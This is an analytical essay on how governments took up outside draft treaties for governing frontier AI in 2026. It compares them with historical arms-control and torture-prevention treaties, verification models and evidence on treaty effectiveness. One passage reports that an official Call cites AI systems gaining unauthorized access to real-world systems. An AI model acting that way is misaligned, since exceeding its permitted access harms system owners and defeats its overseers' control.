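Verification could therefore change the decision by making each government more confident in the other. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and inspection would not help. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such checks would address the worry about cheating, but they would not sway a government that believes winning the race is worth more than a safe draw. Bessent's remarks suggest that some American officials believe this.

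### Which elements governments took up

The table compares the main elements of the draft treaties with the official texts and agreements of September to December 2026.

| Element | In the outside drafts | In official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | MIRI, Miotti and PauseAI | Not in the September Call, the White House accord or the Manchester plan |
| Halt if tests find too much risk | Conditional treaty | Under the Call, states would meet but developers need not stop |
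| Limits on research | MIRI and PauseAI | Burnham warned about self-improving AI but proposed no ban |
| Thresholds | Mostly training compute | Capability thresholds in the Call, without definitions |
| New international body | MIRI, Miotti and PauseAI | The Call asks UN members to explore one |
| Foreign inspectors at data centres | MIRI | Not in the Call, the White House accord or the Manchester plan |
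| Register of chips | MIRI | Not in the Call, the White House accord or the Manchester plan |
| Independent evaluation of models | Conditional treaty | The Call, the Paris declaration, the White House accord and the Manchester plan |
| Direct US–China contact | MIRI, as a step before negotiations | Dialogue and incident channel, September |
| Sanctions or force against violators | MIRI | Not in the Call, the White House accord or the Manchester plan |

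Governments have taken up the proposals that leave companies free to keep training larger models. Independent evaluation is the most widely accepted of these, probably because companies support it and can keep their trade secrets if the evaluator reports only conclusions. The harder provisions would stop profitable work or let foreign officials into sensitive buildings.

### Influence or coincidence

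None of the overlaps proves that an official borrowed from a draft. The strongest evidence of borrowing is the Call's passage on an institution, which combines thresholds with verification, as several drafts do. But in May 2023, before Miotti published his treaty, OpenAI's leaders had proposed something very similar, an international authority to inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power. Officials could have taken the idea from them, from the nuclear inspectorate that OpenAI cited as its model, or from the many academics who have made the same comparison. On 17 September, for example, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, urged governments to treat AI like nuclear weapons and infectious disease. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites.

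Scher and colleagues suggested direct lines between senior officials a year before the US–China channel. But Washington and Moscow had already set up a hotline in 1963, so the US and China did not need a think tank to suggest the idea.

The timing suggests that governments were responding to AI incidents and companies more than to the treaty drafts. Miotti's draft had been public for almost three years and the MIRI agreement for about one when the leaders acted, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Their Call cites AI systems that had gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", as well as warnings from scientists and executives. The Paris declaration lists the Security Council meeting, the September Call and earlier government summits among the work it builds on, but none of the draft treaties. In Britain, Burnham referred to briefings from the AI Security Institute, conversations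 with Amodei and Hassabis, and a recent attack on the government's benefits department that appeared to involve AI.

The White House responded to similar events with an accord that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as making self-regulation the official answer to a run of AI safety failures. Some of the accord's content may have come from the industry. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and he later wrote that the accord advocated similar steps. However, an auditor who checks whether controls work could have far less access than the embedded evaluators he proposed, and independent testing had been a common request for years.

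The companies' influence is easier to trace in the language. In July, their employees issued a statement asking for tools to "pace the frontier". Amodei used the phrase as his title in September, and Guterres spoke of responsible pacing ten days later. The word was not common in diplomacy, though this does not prove that Guterres borrowed it. Amodei's version may even have made a halt less likely, because governments could use it to acknowledge the danger while letting development continue.

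Lawyers also followed the companies' lead. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton published *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. They advised their profession that the executives' warnings demanded urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Several treaty texts already existed by then, so the effort most needed a government willing to sponsor one.

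The campaigns may still have had an effect that does not appear in official texts. A British prime minister who warns about losing control of AI takes less of a political risk if more than 100 parliamentarians have already called for binding rules. American employees and executives may also have found it easier to speak because campaigners had made the subject familiar. But Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind about slowing down after the models changed, which suggests that the earlier campaign did not persuade him.

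## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten texts written outside government. Seven came before a treaty on the same subject, but negotiators worked from the outside text only for the wildlife convention and the two treaties on prison visits. The years run from the version in the first column to the treaty's adoption.

| Outside text | Sponsor state | Forum | Years to treaty | Major powers | Verification proposed | Verification adopted |
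|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' "black box" statement, 1962 | Soviet Union | Geneva committee, then three-power talks | 1, without the boxes | US, Soviet Union and Britain in; France and China out | Sealed seismic stations, few inspections | None; states use their own instruments |
| Anti-satellite treaty, 1983 | None | None | No treaty | None | States' own instruments, joint commission | None |
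| US–Soviet seismic stations, 1986 | None, though Moscow backed the project | Conference on Disarmament, then General Assembly | 10, with a weak link | All five recognised nuclear powers signed; not in force | Stations near test sites | Global sensors; inspections once in force |
| Wildlife trade draft, 1964 | United States | Washington conference | 9 | In | Trade permits | Permits, reports, trade suspensions |
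| Global Pact for the Environment, 2017 | France | General Assembly | No treaty | US and Russia against | Expert committee | None |
| European draft on prison visits, 1983 | None; a parliamentary assembly proposed it | Council of Europe | 4 | Britain and France in; Russia joined, then moved to leave | Visits without fresh consent | The same, with some right to delay |
| UN draft on prison visits, 1980 | Costa Rica | UN human rights commission, then General Assembly | 22 | Britain and France in; US, Russia and China out | Visits without fresh consent | The same, with some right to delay, plus national inspectors |
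| Campaign's landmine treaty, 1997 | Austria and Canada, using an Austrian text | Ottawa process | Under 1 | Britain and France in; US, Russia and China out | Detailed reports; the Red Cross wanted independent investigations | Reports; missions by majority vote |
| Model nuclear convention, 1997 | Costa Rica and Malaysia | General Assembly | 20, to a different text | All nuclear-armed states out | New agency, challenge inspections, citizens' reports | Existing safeguards; disarmament authority still to be named |
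| Elements on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Several states proposed a similar text in 2023 | CCW | No treaty after 7 | US, Russia and China in the talks | Reporting and verification, not designed | None |

How quickly states adopt a treaty is a poor guide to how much an outside draft influenced it. States adopted the landmine treaty within a year of the campaign's draft, but Austria had already circulated its own text. The draft on prison visits took 22 years to get through the UN, but its central rule survived.

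### Why some texts gained support

An outside text needs someone with official standing to put it forward, but this need not be a government. In Europe, a parliamentary assembly put forward the draft on prison visits. A sponsor state doesn't guarantee success, either. Costa Rica submitted both the UN draft on prison visits and the model nuclear convention, and only the first became the basis of a treaty. Willing states could start prison visits by themselves, whereas the model convention would be of little use without the nuclear-armed states. France had far more influence than Costa Rica and still failed with the Global Pact.

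Voting made it easier to finish a text. States could vote in the forums that produced the landmine treaty and the nuclear ban, while the talks on autonomous weapons have stalled in a forum that requires consensus. But voting does not make governments want a treaty. The General Assembly voted 143 to 6 to look into the Global Pact, and its working group then did not recommend a treaty. Any of the three governments negotiating the Partial Test Ban could have blocked it, yet they signed it three weeks after the talks opened because they all wanted it by then.

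A narrow subject probably matters more than a simple text, because it lets a government work out what it would have to give up. The wildlife convention has nearly universal membership, even though it has three lists of species and two kinds of permit. No government took up the American scientists' draft on anti-satellite weapons, which made a few clear demands. Simple demands do help recruit supporters, and the nuclear campaign made faster progress after it replaced a detailed convention with a short ban.

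Visible victims were important to the landmine campaign. Visible harm also seems to have affected which nuclear tests governments banned. Fallout had alarmed the public, so governments banned the tests that spread it and continued testing underground. But supporters of the wildlife convention had no human victims to point to, and governments usually hide the victims of torture.

The idea that states accept treaties that require little of them fits more cases in the table than any other explanation. The United States already restricted wildlife imports when it sponsored CITES, and most parties to the nuclear ban had already promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The idea is circular if the only evidence that a treaty required little of a state is that the state joined, but it is more convincing in these two cases because the earlier laws and promises are on record. The explanation doesn't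 fit heavily mined countries, which took on years of expensive clearance.

### Why states that own the weapon tend to stay out

A weapons ban is hardest on states that rely on the weapon, and they gain little from it unless their rivals join too. Finland gave up landmines under the landmine treaty but got no restraint from Russia in return, and it has now left the treaty. How much a state relies on a weapon matters more than whether it owns any. Britain and France, for example, gave up their landmines but kept their nuclear weapons.

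The Partial Test Ban was different because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain limited their own testing together. But even they accepted it partly because they could keep developing weapons by testing underground. France and China, which had tested much less and would have given up more, did not join.

The countries with the most wildlife exports to limit had a reason to join CITES. They needed buyers, and CITES members can demand comparable documents from non-members, so an exporter could not escape the rules by staying out. Each new member also made importing countries' laws harder to evade. The landmine and nuclear treaties offer no such commercial incentive, and a government that rejects them can still trade freely with their members.

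### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often both gain by agreeing to limit their weapons. In theory, they could prevent cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to this because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see things that would help a rival attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

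In their model, one state may secretly try to build a new weapon while its rival watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability *d*. Success is worth *G* more to the state than being caught, and *S* is what the two sides together gain from having a deal, all of which the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the model's discount on future benefits, a deal can hold only if

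[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that the rival finds out, either because the weapon works and the state reveals it or because the rival detects a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance the weapon works (*p*) is 0.1, the gain if it does (*G*) is 30, the cost of cheating (*k*) is 1 and the reward (*S*) is 5. The right side is then 2, and the deal holds only if the chance of detecting a failed attempt (*d*) is at least one in three.

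If satellites and spies can provide that chance of detection, the state doesn't have to admit anyone. If they can't, it must allow access, but not so much that the rival would rather use what it gains to attack or build up its own weapons than keep the deal. If the most access the state can safely allow gives only a one-in-four chance of detection, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

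Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Those limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out.

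Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons to hide.

In the third period, the Cold War, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed less access. For example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

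These cases show that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, but not how often it does. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but other obstacles could have blocked agreements in those periods.

The test ban fits the theory well. The Soviet Union saw inspectors as potential spies, yet in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they would not expose Soviet territory. The sealed boxes of 1962 and the seismic stations of 1986 were meant to detect explosions while revealing little else.

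The theory also helps explain why some treaties need more checking than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the military balance less. The model nuclear convention aimed for zero and had the most intrusive inspections in the table. Landmine negotiators could accept much weaker checks because a few hundred hidden mines would not decide a war.

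It explains less about the 2017 nuclear ban. No nuclear-armed state took part, so the negotiators had no warheads of their own to protect. They postponed the details because they expected to settle them with the first state that agreed to disarm.

A broader ban can sometimes be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, though the economic cost might have been too high. CITES applies a similar idea on a small scale by letting its parties regulate trade in a species that is not threatened if customs officers could mistake it for one that is.

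Coe and Vaynman also suggest using an outside monitor that reveals only whether a state has complied. Both sides have to trust the monitor, however, and American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman expect better remote sensors to help, and think open societies should find it easier to reach agreements with each other.

A change of leadership can also alter how a government sees the risk. By 1987 the Soviet political leadership had concluded that its military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic uncertainty, including leadership transitions, can open the way to arms control. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated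 risk on intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise fits the second pattern and may also explain why American scientists could install instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986, although the idea had produced no results in 1962.

### Why the torture treaties kept their inspections

Negotiators could weaken the checks in most weapons treaties and still have a ban to sign. The treaty on prison visits was different because governments had already outlawed torture, so without the visits it would have added almost nothing. Opponents could delay the treaty, narrow it or stay out, but they could not drop the visits and keep its main promise.

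Prison visits also reveal little that would help a foreign army. The main risk to a government is embarrassment, and it can accept visits without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

Some of the trade-off remained, since both treaties let governments postpone visits for reasons such as national defence. Iraq's experience suggests that the problem would be worse for a repressive government, whose security services may use the same buildings to hold prisoners and protect the leadership. Such governments also have the strongest reason not to join. The torture treaties therefore have a different limit from the weapons bans, in that they provide strong inspections but the prisons that most need them are often in countries that have not joined.

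### Whether treaties without the great powers change behaviour

Bower (*Norms Without the Great Powers*, 2015) argues that a treaty can create social expectations that affect even governments that reject it. He chose landmines as a hard case because the United States, Russia and China had not joined the treaty. He found widespread changes in behaviour among both members and non-members, including the United States. On this view, a rule can work without the great powers enforcing it, and even they can't fully ignore it.

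E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's 2017 book on the subject says that over the previous two decades people had come to accept that strong rules with incomplete membership might be better than weak rules that include everyone. Sceptics reply that only willing states join, so good behaviour among members may only show who chose to join. For example, a country that never intended to use mines will comply perfectly with a ban on them.

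A treaty's influence is easier to show when states gave up something they valued. Members of the mine ban treaty destroyed their mine stockpiles, which supports Bower's argument. His argument is weaker for non-members, because the main limits on their mine exports came before the treaty.

Events since Bower wrote count against his argument. Russia never accepted the ban, and Global Rift reports that mines and unexploded ordnance may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine since Russia invaded. Five members have left the treaty, and Human Rights Watch says new use and production of mines are undermining it. The ban seems to have influenced governments that felt fairly safe, and some of them left when they no longer felt that way. But Norway, which borders Russia, has stayed in, so fear alone does not determine whether a government leaves.

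### The 2022 review of treaty effects

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of what treaties achieve, in the journal *PNAS*. They analysed 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

The studies measured very different outcomes, such as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result to a *Z*-statistic:

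*Z* = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimate. Converting estimates to *Z* scores allows unlike results to be combined, but it mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the study. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives the same *Z* as an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. The combined scores are therefore better at showing whether treaties had a detectable effect than how large that effect was.

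Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The review found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported that environmental and human rights treaties may have done more harm than good, which goes further than the review's general finding. The clearest example of harm was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the review associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break them.

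Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that the review linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. If that is right, most of the verification measures in the table would do little by themselves to improve results.

But the evidence on enforcement is thin. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that enforcement mechanisms existed in two of the five environmental treaties, nine of the 20 on trade and finance, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security matters. The finding for treaties outside trade and finance therefore rests on two out of 33, both environmental, and anything else those two had in common could explain it. The review cannot show that sanctions would work in a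 weapons treaty because it included no weapons treaty that had them.

Verification may still be useful, especially when it leads to penalties, because sanctions need evidence of a violation. Under CITES, for example, parties use permits and reports to decide when to recommend suspending trade. Carver and Handley's 2016 study of torture prevention also linked independent monitoring to less torture.

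Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because drafters had to satisfy more governments. This is a warning for campaigns that measure progress by the number of supporting states. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured them at signing than at ratification. Poirier and Hoffman think the social side of negotiating may matter more than the legal force that follows, which would support Bower. But states may also sign when they have already decided to change, and then the measured effect would include changes the treaty did not cause.

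### Famous treaties and forgotten drafts

The review covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that Poirier and Hoffman say exist. Researchers can study only treaties with suitable data, and they have more reason to choose famous ones. Drafts that never became treaties are even harder to study, because they have no members to count and often no historian has written about them.

Studying a larger share of the successful drafts than of the failed ones makes outside drafting look more successful than it is. Suppose outsiders wrote 100 drafts and five became treaties. A historian who studied all five successes and five of the failures would see a success rate of 50% instead of 5%. Comparing only the successes can also mislead. If all five had a sponsor state, sponsorship would look decisive. But if 45 of the failures also had one, only one in ten sponsored drafts would have succeeded.

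The failed drafts in the table are all ones that attracted attention. A presidential summit launched the Global Pact, and the anti-satellite treaty's drafters presented it to a Senate committee. A typical failed draft probably got much less far.

Participants have also written much of the research on outside groups, including histories of the landmine ban and the 1986 seismic project. Their knowledge is valuable, but people whose drafts had no effect have less reason to write about them. Successive versions of a text are better evidence because they show what changed after an outsider asked for it. The evidence for outside influence is therefore strongest for prison visits and weaker for the test ban.

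Some drafts that seem to have failed may only be slow to take effect. In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross published draft rules to protect civilians from bombing. Governments did little with them, but some of the same ideas appeared in the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions. In 1987 the UN draft on prison visits was seven years old, and no UN treaty was in sight. It is therefore too early to count the campaign's proposals on autonomous weapons as a failure.
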